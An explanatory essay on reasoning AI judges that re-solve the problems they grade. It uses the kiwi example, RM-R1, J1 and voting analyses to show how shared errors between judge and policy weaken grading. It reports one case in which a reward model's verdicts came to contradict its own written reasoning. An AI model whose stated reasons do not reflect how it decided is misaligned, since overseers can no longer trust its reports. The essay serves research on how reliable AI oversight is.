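# Shared errors when an AI judge re-solves the problem it is grading

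## What a reasoning judge is and what its written reasons are for

Developers of large language models often have one model, called a judge, grade the answers of another. They use its verdicts to rank models, filter training data, and train the model whose answers it grades. Some judges give only a score, while reasoning judges have learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out their thinking before the verdict. When a problem has a definite answer, a reasoning judge tends to start by solving it and then compare the two answers, as a teacher without an answer sheet might. This method catches any error that the judge does not also make.

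Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added irrelevant clauses to school mathematics problems, and they print the answers of two models that made the same mistake on one of them. In that problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. Small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the second model both subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's total and answered 185.

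Suppose one of the two models is the policy, the model whose answers are being graded, and the other is the judge. The policy answers 185. The judge adds up the kiwis from Friday, Saturday and Sunday, subtracts the five small ones, also gets 185, and passes the answer. All the arithmetic in its written reasons is correct, so anyone skimming them would become more confident in a wrong number. The grading step is an illustration, since Mirzadeh and colleagues did not have either model grade the other, and models from 2024 don't show which problems current models get wrong. But the pattern does not depend on this particular problem. It is called a shared error, which means that the policy and the judge reach the same wrong answer and the judge therefore marks it correct.

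### Policies, judges and rewards

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006 names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions, through imitation of good example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Lambert argues that the base model determines most of what the finished model can do, at least when post-training is light. Two models built from the same base therefore start with the same knowledge, and quite possibly with the same tendencies to misread. A model family is a set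 of models from one developer's line that share a base model or most of their training data.

Reinforcement learning is the stage where grades enter. The word "policy" comes from older work on control problems, where it means a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given situation. For a language model the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. A training step runs roughly as follows. The policy writes several answers to the same problem, eight in the set-up of Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. A grader gives each answer a number, the reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread, which leaves a positive value *A* for answers that did better than their siblings and a negative one for those that did worse. It then nudges the policy's parameters θ in the direction

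$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where *x* is the problem, *y* the answer, and π the probability that the policy gives to that answer. A positive *A* makes the answer more likely next time and a negative *A* makes it less likely. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If the grader gives 185 full marks and some other answer in the group gets less, training makes 185 more likely.

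Some problems have an answer key, a reference answer known to be right from a source other than the judge. A short program can check an answer against the key, so no judge is necessary. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no key. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) say they used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge because nearly all their questions were open-ended, rules for grading the answers were hard to write, and human ratings were slow and costly. Wang describes developers also using judges in training, as a source of reward "where no hand-written verifier exists".

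A judge that grades without an answer key is reference-free. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), notes that such grading suffers in areas where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. Zheng and colleagues also tried what they call reference-guided grading on mathematics problems, but the reference was GPT-4's own answer, which they had the model produce in a separate run and then pasted into the grading prompt. This reference is not an answer key, because it will be wrong if GPT-4 solves the problem wrongly.

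Judges grade in two main formats. In pointwise grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, or a pass or fail. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. The two formats can disagree. Li and colleagues note that an answer with a pointwise score of 5 may still fail to beat one with a score of 4 when the judge compares them directly. A shared error also has different effects in each format. Suppose the judge works out 185 for Oliver's kiwis when the correct answer is 190. In pointwise grading, it passes a wrong answer of 185. In pairwise grading, if the choice is between 185 and 190, it picks the wrong answer over the right one.

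A pass-or-fail judge can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the judge passes, and its rate is a share of all wrong answers. A false rejection is a right answer that the judge fails, and its rate is a share of all right answers. Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the judge fails 6 of the right ones and passes 10 of the wrong ones. The false rejection rate is 6 in 60, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. The judge passes 64 answers in all, so a developer who looks only at the pass rate thinks the policy slightly better than it is. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the general relation, which in plainer letters is

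$$p = a(1 - r) + (1 - a)f$$

with *p* the pass rate, *a* the policy's true accuracy, *r* the false rejection rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. Without an answer key the developer observes only *p*. A pass rate can climb because the policy gets more answers right or because more of its wrong answers get through, and the number looks the same either way.

The literature has no settled names for these errors. Zhou counts a wrong answer that passes as a false positive. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes tools for doing economic theory with language models, counts the same error as a false negative, because its verifier looks for flaws and has missed one.

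### From a number to a rationale

The older kind of grader is the scalar reward model. Its developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts words with a part that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. In its common form the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where *r* is the score, $y_c$ the answer people chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. Lambert mentions that the starting point is usually the same instruction-tuned model that reinforcement learning will go on to improve. So grader and graded often shared an ancestor well before anyone built reasoning judges.

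One kind of judge falls between the scalar model and the reasoning judge because it uses words but gives no reasons. Wang shows a model a problem and a solution, asks whether the final answer is correct, Yes or No, and turns the relative strength of the two words into a score. In one case from these training runs, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly gets 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a larger model from the policy's own family, gives the solution 0.82 and passes it. A reader has only this score, which doesn't show whether the judge made the same addition mistake or never added the numbers.

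A reasoning judge also writes text before or with its verdict, called its rationale. For example, *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of judges, also called RM-R1, that were trained first to imitate reasoning written by stronger models and then with reinforcement learning. RM-R1 grades pairwise. Its instructions tell it to classify each question as either ordinary conversation or reasoning, which includes mathematics and code. For conversation, it draws up criteria, gives them weights and justifies them. For reasoning, it must first solve the question itself, mark off its solution, and then evaluate the two answers using that solution as a reference. The answer a judge works out this way is called its own solution, and grading by comparison with it is called re-solving.

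Chen and colleagues say the written text makes the judge more transparent. They call scalar models "opaque, offering no intermediate reasoning steps to justify the model's decisions". They concede that earlier judges which wrote explanations often reasoned superficially, but they call RM-R1's reasoning "highly interpretable and coherent" and the whole procedure a "structured, interpretable, and verifiable judging process". Zheng and colleagues had already listed "explainability" as one of two main benefits of language-model judges, along with scale, and Li and colleagues had already said they expected a judge's explanation to let users understand how it decides. A later survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), makes a slightly more cautious claim, that an explicit critique "can improve interpretability" and may make the judge more robust.

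Chen and colleagues support this with a case study. On a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 gives accuracy the most weight and faults one answer for including symptoms that are not typical of the disease, while a judge without the imitation stage credits the same answer for being long and well organised. RM-R1's written marking is clearly better. However, their scheme classes this as a conversation-type question, so RM-R1 wrote criteria but no solution. A reader can also find a text clear, relevant and well organised without learning whether the verdict resulted from it.

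### A record, an argument, a second opinion

"Transparent" covers several different things that a person might want from a rationale, and a rationale can supply one of them without the others.

Someone who has to debug a judge, or decide whether to trust it on the next thousand answers, wants a true record of how it reached its verdict. But a model can write a reasonable text and reach its verdict by some other route. Sometimes the text and the verdict visibly disagree. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward model that began to give verdicts at odds with its own reasoning when its training rewarded the rationale and ignored the verdict. The problem is harder to detect when the text and verdict agree but the text had no effect on the verdict. For example, the judge might have passed 185 whatever it had written first. Reading the text can't reveal this, so somebody has to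 intervene, for instance by altering the reasoning and checking whether the verdict changes.

Unlike a record, an argument can be good regardless of where it came from, just as a valid proof stays valid if its author first guessed the theorem. A reader judges it by going through the steps and checking whether they hold. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the two in its title: "causally important" reasoning would make a good record, and "verifiable" reasoning would make a good argument. One of the paper's tools is a second model that has to predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. This is a sensible test of whether reasoning can be followed, but flawed reasoning can pass it. Anyone who follows the kiwi derivation will reach 185. To find the flaw, the reader has to go back to the question and ask what the size of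 a kiwi has to do with the count.

The rationale also offers a second opinion, and a reader needs only its final number to use it. If a judge works on the problem separately and reaches the policy's answer, that is some reason to believe the answer. The more independent the judge is, the stronger the reason. Independence can fail in two ways that need different remedies.

A judge told to solve a problem itself may instead copy from an answer it is grading. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to solve each problem on its own before grading. One question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10, and the correct answer is 19. One of the two submitted solutions listed the integers from −14 to 4 but miscounted them as 20. GPT-4's supposedly independent working reproduced that solution, including the miscount, and GPT-4 declared it the winner. GPT-4 got 19 when asked the same question without seeing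 any answers, so the submitted solution had misled it. Zhou therefore distinguishes judges that commit to their own answer before using the policy's answer from judges whose solving has already been influenced by it. A judge that has truly committed first can then compare its answer with the policy's without losing its independence.

The judge may also be wrong without copying anything, because whatever misled the policy misleads the judge too. In the kiwi case, hiding the policy's answer does not help, because a judge that never sees it still subtracts the five small kiwis. *Theorist Toolbox* acknowledges this weakness in its own procedure, in which one model proposes results and another attacks them. It says that "a flawed lemma that both the proposer and the verifier share" would go undetected. The paper treats surviving the attack as evidence that a result is correct, but not as proof.

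The problem about Oliver's kiwis shows how much the value of a judge's derivation can differ across the three uses. The derivation may be a completely accurate record of how the judge reached its verdict. As an argument, it can be inspected, and a careful reader could refute it in a minute. As a second opinion on whether 185 is right, it is worth very little if the judge and the policy were both bound to make that subtraction.

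When a judge re-solves the problem, its written reasons serve mostly as a second opinion, because the verdict now depends on whether its answer matches the policy's. A match is weaker evidence of correctness the more often judge and policy make the same mistakes, and a common base model makes shared mistakes more likely. Re-solving also affects the other two uses. A rationale that consists mainly of the judge's own solution supports the judge's answer but may say little about the policy's steps, so a reader who wants to know where the policy went wrong could find nothing to check. The rationale is a true record of how the judge decided only if the verdict really follows from that solution, and the judge would have failed the policy's answer had its own come out differently.

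## How training leads a judge to solve the problem first

The first AI judges to solve problems before grading them did so because researchers instructed them to. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured how much this instruction helped GPT-4 grade mathematics. GPT-4 compared answers from two weak models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten mathematics questions. It judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, for a total of 20 judgments. A judgment counted as a failure if it called an incorrect answer correct.

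GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20 with the ordinary prompt. It failed 6 times when the prompt told it to work out its own answer before grading, and 3 times when the prompt included its own solution from a separate run.

The fall from 14 to 6 is hard to attribute to chance. The further fall to 3 could come from as few as two questions, although it is consistent with the copying that Zheng and colleagues saw when GPT-4 solved a problem with the submitted answers in view. Their count covers only wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted, so it leaves out the right answers that a judge rejects because its own solution is wrong. GPT-4 had no special training as a judge here, so the result shows the effect of prompting alone. In 2025 several groups began to train judges with reinforcement learning, and some included the solving step in the training prompt.

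### RM-R1 and the instruction to solve

Under RM-R1's prompt, the judge classifies each task as chat or reasoning, and solves reasoning tasks itself before comparing answers. Reasoning tasks include mathematics, code and anything else that requires specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. The judge puts its own final answer between solution tags, then evaluates the two answers it was given for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning, "referencing your own solution". Chen and colleagues explain that correctness matters most on such tasks, and that general grading criteria may help less than seeing whether the judge can solve the problem.

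RM-R1 already has both answers in its prompt when it starts to solve the problem. GPT-4 failed 6 times out of 20 with this arrangement, which lacks the protection of solving the problem in a separate run. Training may have made RM-R1 better at ignoring the answers, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

RM-R1 learned the procedure in two stages, starting with imitation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote judgments for slightly under 9,000 pairs of answers, about 12% of the training data. Roughly a quarter of these judgments were wrong, mostly on the harder chat tasks. Chen and colleagues gave each failed judgment to OpenAI's o3 together with the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a new text that arrived at it. According to the appendix, only this corrected quarter was written to justify a known label, although the paper's formal description suggests that every training text was. A judge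 that imitates the corrected texts practises defending a given conclusion, so its rationale may not report the real cause of its verdict. Claude probably wrote most of the solutions to mathematics problems without seeing the label.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, with the judge now in the position of the policy. Its whole text, from the task type to the verdict, counts as one answer, and the reward is

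$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward does not depend on what the judge writes between the solution tags, so a judge that writes a wrong solution but picks the right answer still gets the full +1. Chen and colleagues also tried adding a reward for correct formatting, but it made no significant difference. About two thirds of the roughly 72,000 training pairs were reasoning tasks, so RM-R1 often practiced solving a problem before judging answers to it.

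### What the ablation isolates

To see which parts of the recipe matter, Chen and colleagues trained versions with some parts left out, a procedure called an ablation. They started each time from the same model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 32 billion parameters, and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. These are the scores on its reasoning category:

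| Version | Does the prompt ask for a solution? | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no judge training | – | 86.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | No | 94.4 |
| The same, with written criteria for every task | No | 94.2 |
| The same, with task sorting | Yes, on reasoning tasks | 96.3 |
| Full RM-R1, with imitation first | Yes, on reasoning tasks | 95.2 |

Most of the improvement, 8.1 points, came with reinforcement learning and a prompt with instructions only to compare the two responses, write an evaluation and give a verdict, not to solve the problem. In this version, the judge also received one point for correct format, the same as for a correct verdict. The instruction to solve was added together with task sorting, and the score rose by 2.1 points. That gain might come from solving, or from no longer having to draw up criteria for a mathematics problem. It might also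 be noise, since Chen and colleagues give a single figure for each version and no spread over repeated runs. The imitation stage then lowered the reasoning score by 1.1 points but raised the ordinary chat score from 92.3 to 95.3.

RewardBench is also not very sensitive to whether a judge reasons before giving its verdict. Chen and colleagues trained another version to output only the verdict, and it scored 90.9 over the whole benchmark, half a point below RM-R1. On RM-Bench, which depends more on reasoning, the gap was wider, at 75.4 against 79.1.

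The version trained only with reinforcement learning is the most useful for studying where re-solving comes from. If that judge began solving problems without being told to, the habit would explain a good part of its 8 points. In a similar run with a 14-billion-parameter model, the judge's texts grew steadily longer, which Chen and colleagues interpreted as the model gradually learning to reason. But the longer texts may contain solutions or just longer comparisons, and they did not count how many contained each.

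Other RM-R1 judges started from models that had already learned to imitate the long reasoning texts of DeepSeek's R1. The prompt printed for these judges has no sorting step and no instruction to solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, while the version with the explicit instruction reached 80.2%. The two started from very different models, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the instruction. But the higher score shows that a judge can grade mathematics well without being told to solve the problem first.

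### J1 and the optional reference answer

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) left more of the choice to the judge. They trained two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. For 5,000 pairs, they took problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers, and matched a good solution with one whose result differed from the answer key. The other 17,000 started from real users' requests. A model wrote a distorted version of each request and answered that version, which produced a plausible reply to the wrong question. The judge received a reward of 1 for picking the better answer and 0 otherwise. In one variant, it received the 1 only if it picked correctly with the answers in both orders.

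J1's prompt asks for criteria, a detailed comparison and, "when helpful, a reference answer". The prompt therefore suggests the habit, and the judge decides when to follow the suggestion. A second kind of judge, which scores one answer at a time, has a firmer prompt that asks for a concrete ideal or reference answer "if possible" and then for a comparison with it. Whitehouse and colleagues report that their trained judges write reference answers, compare the responses with them, and recheck correctness. They give examples of this, but not the share of texts that contain a reference answer or how often the Llama models wrote one before training.

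The 70-billion-parameter model improved from 73.1% to 86.0% on the MATH portion of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a large benchmark for judges. It also improved from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs where the judge gets credit only if it is right in both orders. It improved less on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 61.2% to 65.9%, and barely at all on pairs that human users had voted on, from 65.9% to 66.3%. The smaller judge, which can presumably solve fewer problems, gained 7 points on MATH, compared with 13 for the larger one.

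Re-solving would produce this pattern because it would help a lot where a problem has one right answer that the judge can often find, and hardly at all where people vote on what they like. But the 5,000 training problems also came from MATH, so practice on the same kind of problem could account for the biggest gain.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison. It describes judges trained with the same reward of +1 or −1 for the verdict, using a prompt that lists criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness but does not ask for a solution. It compares them with a judge trained from the same starting model on the same data to give its verdict straight away. At 32 billion parameters, the judge that wrote out its thinking scored 98.3 on RewardBench's reasoning category, against 90.9 for the other judge. It scored lower on ordinary chat (94.7 against 96.1) and hard chat (81.1 against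 85.1). Thinking before the verdict therefore helped where answers can be right or wrong, but seems to have slightly lowered scores on conversation. These scores don't show what the judge does while it is thinking.

### Why a reward on the verdict favours re-solving

None of these rewards is explicitly for re-solving the problem. The claim that they encourage it anyway is inferred from the incentives they create, and nobody has measured the effect directly.

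During reinforcement learning, RM-R1 writes seven judgments of the same pair of responses. Training makes the whole text of the better judgments more likely, including sentences that had no bearing on the verdict. A way of judging therefore becomes more common if it reaches the right verdict more often than the alternatives.

Suppose one of the two answers is right and the other wrong, and the judge works out the right answer itself with probability *s*. It then picks the answer that matches and earns +1. If its own solution is wrong, there is some probability *m* that it coincides with the wrong answer on offer, in which case the judge picks that one and earns −1. Otherwise its solution matches neither answer and it guesses, which earns 0 on average. The expected reward for re-solving is

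$$R_{\text{re-solve}} = s - (1 - s)\,m$$

A judge that solves 90% of the problems, and whose wrong solutions match the wrong answer in the pair 30% of the time, would earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.87 on average, which corresponds to the right verdict on 93.5% of pairs. A second judge might instead look for a faulty step in both answers and guess when it finds none. If it finds the fault with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, it earns *d* on average, so it would have to find the fault in 87% of the wrong answers to match the first judge.

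If a judge solves only 30% of harder problems and its wrong solutions match the wrong answer half the time, it scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. It would do better by looking for faulty steps, or even by judging style. So the incentive to re-solve depends on whether the judge can solve most of its training problems.

Locating the error brings no extra reward. If one judge explains which step of an answer fails and another only notices that the final number differs from its own, both earn +1 for the same correct verdict. A judge that finds the faulty step but then picks the wrong answer earns −1. Solving problems is also the skill most practised by models with earlier training on mathematics and code, so they can rely on it from the start of judge training.

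One objection is that checking can be much easier than solving. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, a separate project from RM-R1, print a case in which a judge has to compare two proposed solutions of

$$x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$$

The proposals are *x* = 2 and *x* = 0. Substituting 2 gives −20 and substituting 0 gives −24, so the judge can tell that both are wrong without finding the real root, 4. The example also shows that a model may skip this easy check. A model-written note beside it rates how much reasoning the comparison requires. The note describes substitution as straightforward, then calls *x* = 2 a correct solution.

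*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers broader evidence that checking can be easier than solving. Three models solved open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then checked their own steps, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. Each model's checks agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than the model had got right. The paper concludes that a checker may not have to be as strong as the model it checks. This is encouraging, but a checker can match the solver's score without catching a single error, because if it approves every step, it agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that are right. To score higher, it has to catch more errors than the number of correct steps it rejects, and it could still miss many errors.

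Checking is therefore a real alternative to solving the problem, and developers can ask for it. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do this in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, where they prompt judges to choose among existing answers without re-solving the problem. A reward based on the verdict alone will teach a judge to check steps only if checking produces more correct verdicts on the training problems than solving them does.

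### What an answer key can correct

The term (1 − *s*)*m* in the formula is the rate of shared errors. It lowers the judge's reward, which is the main reason not to assume that training makes the problem worse. When the label comes from an answer key, a judge is penalized whenever it repeats the mistake in the wrong answer. Suppose the problem about Oliver's kiwis were in the training set, with 190 and 185 as the two answers. The judge would earn −1 if it subtracted the five small kiwis and picked 185, and +1 if it counted them and picked 190. Training would then make it more likely to count them, and it might also become more careful about irrelevant details in other problems.

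How well this works depends on whether the judge ever gets the problem right. If two of seven judgments count the small kiwis and five subtract them, the average reward is about −0.43. Subtracting that average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right judgment an advantage of about +1.6 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces the rare right reading. If all seven subtract the kiwis, they all earn the average reward of −1 and every advantage is zero, so the judge learns nothing from the label. An answer key thus corrects mistakes that a judge makes some of the time but may not correct the ones it makes most consistently, which are also the ones it is most likely to share with another model from the same base.

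How much a judge learns about shared errors also depends on how the wrong answers in its training pairs were produced. J1's wrong answers to MATH problems are mistakes that a language model made, so a judge with similar weaknesses will sometimes repeat them and lose reward. RM-R1's 8,000 code pairs come from a dataset whose makers had a model plant bugs in working programs. A judge that writes its own program is unlikely to reproduce a planted bug, so *m* is close to zero and the judge learns little about shared errors from the pair. The same is true of J1's 17,000 pairs in which the worse answer replies to a distorted request.

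Some labels come from another model instead of an answer key. JudgeLRM was trained on scores that GPT-4 assigned, and most of its reward depends on ranking the two answers as GPT-4 did. If GPT-4 had made the kiwi mistake, a judge that made it too would have been rewarded for it. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes a mixture in which GPT-4o labelled about 80,000 pairs and a program checked about 180,000 others against known answers. The 32-billion-parameter judge trained on some of both, while the mixture for the 7-billion-parameter judge left out the program-checked pairs.

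Even perfect labels correct the judge only on the training problems and similar ones. Developers want judges most for questions that have no answer key, and many of these will be harder than the training set. A judge that has learned to re-solve will presumably keep doing so on these questions, with a lower *s* and no penalty when its solution and the policy's answer are wrong in the same way. The size of *m* on such questions depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are, which a training score doesn't measure.

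### Counts of what trained judges write

If rewarding the verdict favours re-solving, a judge should write out its own solution more often as training goes on. None of the papers on RM-R1, J1, the reward reasoning models and JudgeLRM counts how often this happens over training, and no other direct count from 2025 or 2026 has been found.

The closest available evidence suggests that training can move a judge away from solving the problem first. *Reward Reasoning Model* searched the texts written by its 32-billion-parameter judge, and by the model it was trained from, for words that mark four patterns of reasoning. Words for comparing options appeared in 89.8% of the trained judge's texts, up from 85.3%. Words for self-checking rose from 52.8% to 63.3%, and words for switching to another approach from 33.7% to 40.6%. Words for breaking the problem down fell from 16.9% to 8.4%. The paper interprets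 this as a sign that the starting model was more inclined to tackle the problem directly, and that training moved it towards comparing the two answers.

Keyword counts are a crude measure, because a judge can solve a problem without announcing that it is breaking it down, and the count doesn't show whether the text contains the judge's own final answer. In one excerpt, on a coding task, the trained judge writes "Let me test it with some examples" and "neither assistant provided that solution", so it seems to have tested a submitted program and also had its own solution in mind. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always adds re-solving. This judge started from a model that had already learned to reason at length about problems, so it may have already had the habit of re-solving and then learned to compare. The pairwise format encourages comparison, because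 once a judge finds where two answers diverge, it only has to settle that point.

JudgeLRM's texts follow another pattern. It is prompted to evaluate both answers step by step, not to produce a solution, and Chen, Hu and colleagues say it often examines the first answer, then the second, and then compares them. In their main example, on study notes about American history, it checks individual facts, correcting the claim that the United States was founded in 1775, but never writes study notes of its own. They show this behaviour through selected cases, and most of their test questions do not have a single answer to work out.

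To test whether training leads a judge to solve the problem first, someone could use the ablation version of RM-R1 that had reinforcement learning but no instruction to write a solution. They would have to run it on problems with known answers before and after training, and record how often it reaches its own answer before evaluating the two it is given. Solutions would be easiest to count in the full RM-R1, because a short program could extract the text between its solution tags. But its prompt tells it to write a solution, so a high count would mainly show that it follows instructions.

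## What agreement with the judge's own answer proves

A judge that only re-solved the problem would pass the policy's answer exactly when it matched the judge's own. Real judges do other things too, but this case shows how strongly a match supports the answer. The analysis assumes for now that every problem has one right answer.

Such a judge fails a right answer only when its own solution is wrong, so the false rejection rate is

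$$r = P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{policy right})$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". A wrong answer gets through only if the judge also goes wrong on that problem and lands on the same wrong answer. Let *e* be the chance that the judge errs when the policy has erred, and let *m* again be the chance that its wrong solution matches the wrong answer in front of it. The false acceptance rate is then

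$$f = e \times m$$

A judge and a policy can both get a problem wrong and the verdict can still be correct. On the problem about Oliver's kiwis, a judge that forgets to double Friday's number for Sunday gets 146. The policy answered 185, which is also wrong, and the judge rejects it because the two numbers differ.

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is how much more often the judge passes an answer when it is right than when it is wrong:

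$$L = \frac{1 - r}{f}$$

To use it, write the policy's accuracy *a* as odds, right answers to wrong ones, and multiply:

$$\text{odds after acceptance} = \frac{a}{1 - a} \times L$$

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, which means that the acceptance was worth nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy and the judge each solve 70% of problems. Out of 1,000 problems, each gets 700 right and 300 wrong. How much their agreement proves depends on which 300 problems the judge gets wrong.

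If the errors are independent, the judge errs equally often whether the policy was right or wrong. It errs on 30% of the 700 problems the policy got right, so it passes 490 right answers and fails 210. It also errs on 30% of the 300 problems the policy got wrong, or 90 problems. Two wrong answers have a 10% chance of matching, so the judge passes 9 of those 90 wrong answers. Therefore *r* is 0.3, *f* is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.03, or about 23. Acceptance raises the odds that an answer is right from 2.33 (700 / 300) to about 54. Of the 499 accepted answers, 490, or 98%, are right.

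Now suppose that the judge errs on 60% of the problems the policy got wrong, and gives the policy's wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Its overall accuracy is the same as before, but 180 of its 300 errors are now on problems the policy got wrong, which leaves 120 for the 700 problems the policy got right. The false rejection rate falls to 120 / 700, or 17%, and the judge passes 580 right answers. Of the 180 problems that both got wrong, the judge gives the policy's answer on 108, so *f* is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The likelihood ratio is 0.83 / 0.36, or about 2.3, and 580 of the 688 accepted answers are right, which is 84%.

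In the limiting case, the judge always agrees with the policy, whether the policy is right or wrong. It accepts 100% of both correct and incorrect answers, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors | Judge always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed, of 700 | 490 | 580 | 700 |
| Wrong answers passed, of 300 | 9 | 108 | 300 |
| Share of all answers passed | 50% | 69% | 100% |
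| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 23 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 98% | 84% | 70% |

The pass rate is a misleading way to compare the judges. The judge with shared errors passes more answers, and its pass rate of 69% happens to be very close to the policy's true accuracy of 70%. Someone who knew that accuracy and chose the judge whose pass rate was closer to it would pick the one whose acceptances carry a tenth of the weight as evidence.

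In this example, agreement is weaker evidence mostly because *m* is high. If the judge erred on 60% of the policy's errors but its wrong answers still matched only 10% of the time, the ratio would be about 14 and 97% of accepted answers would be right. If its errors were independent but wrong answers matched 60% of the time, the ratio would be 3.9 and 90% of accepted answers would be right. High values of *m* do occur. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that erred on multiple-choice law questions chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Wrong answers match more easily on such questions than on ones with free numerical answers, because there are only a few options.

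Shared errors change the evidence from a rejection much less than the evidence from agreement. The likelihood ratio of a rejection is *r* / (1 − *f*), and a ratio below 1 counts against the answer. It is 0.31 with independent errors and 0.27 with shared ones. In both cases, roughly four in ten rejected answers are right, because a judge that solves 70% of problems often has the wrong solution itself.

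How much to trust an accepted answer also depends on how often the policy is right. On harder problems, where the policy is right only 30% of the time, an acceptance with a ratio of 23 raises the probability that the answer is correct to 91%, while one with a ratio of 2.3 raises it to about 50%.

### Asking the judge many times

One remedy is to run the judge repeatedly on the same problem and take its most common answer as its own solution. This works well against slips. Suppose a judge mistakenly subtracts the five small kiwis in 40% of its runs, getting 185, and gets 190 in the rest. If the policy's answer is 185, a single run passes it 40% of the time, while a majority of nine runs passes it only 27% of the time.

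But if the judge subtracts the small kiwis in 60% of its runs, the majority of nine gets 185 in 73% of cases, and more runs make it worse. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound that shows how quickly. Let γ be the lead of the most frequent answer over the runner-up, as a difference in probability, and *n* the number of different answers that the model might give. With *K* independent runs, the vote returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

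$$1 - (n - 1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

In the kiwi case, *n* is 2 and γ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a vote over 200 runs returns 185 at least 98% of the time. The bound holds whether or not the answer is right. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also proves this as a limit, showing that if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance of a correct vote goes to zero as the number of runs grows.

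Experiments on models that solve problems rather than grade them suggest how often this matters. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting with two small models on 198 hard science problems. Large gains on a few problems raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for a Qwen model and from 27% to 31% for a Llama model. But voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for Qwen and 66% for Llama, because the correct answers each model occasionally gave on single runs were outvoted.

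Better ways of choosing among the runs also have a limit. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 responses from each of three models on 150 questions, and the majority was right 78% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have found it in the other 57%.

Voting therefore makes a judge's solutions steadier and often better, but, like training on an answer key, it can leave the judge's most consistent errors uncorrected.

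### Why separate work does not make errors independent

People relied on a second computation to check the first long before language models existed. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine that recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers". Babbage wrote in 1837 that a complicated formula could be arranged in two quite different ways, and that if the results agreed, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all".

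From the 1970s, Avizienis and others at UCLA developed the idea into N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. With only two versions, a disagreement leaves no majority but still gives a warning. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system disconnects if the difference between two programs is large enough.

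*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a proposal by some engineers to use agreement as a test of correctness. Working out the right output for every test of a real-time system is slow and expensive, so they proposed running two separately written versions of a program on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever the versions agreed. An AI judge that re-solves the problem it is grading uses essentially the same method, and it depends on the same assumption, that two separate efforts will seldom produce the same wrong output.

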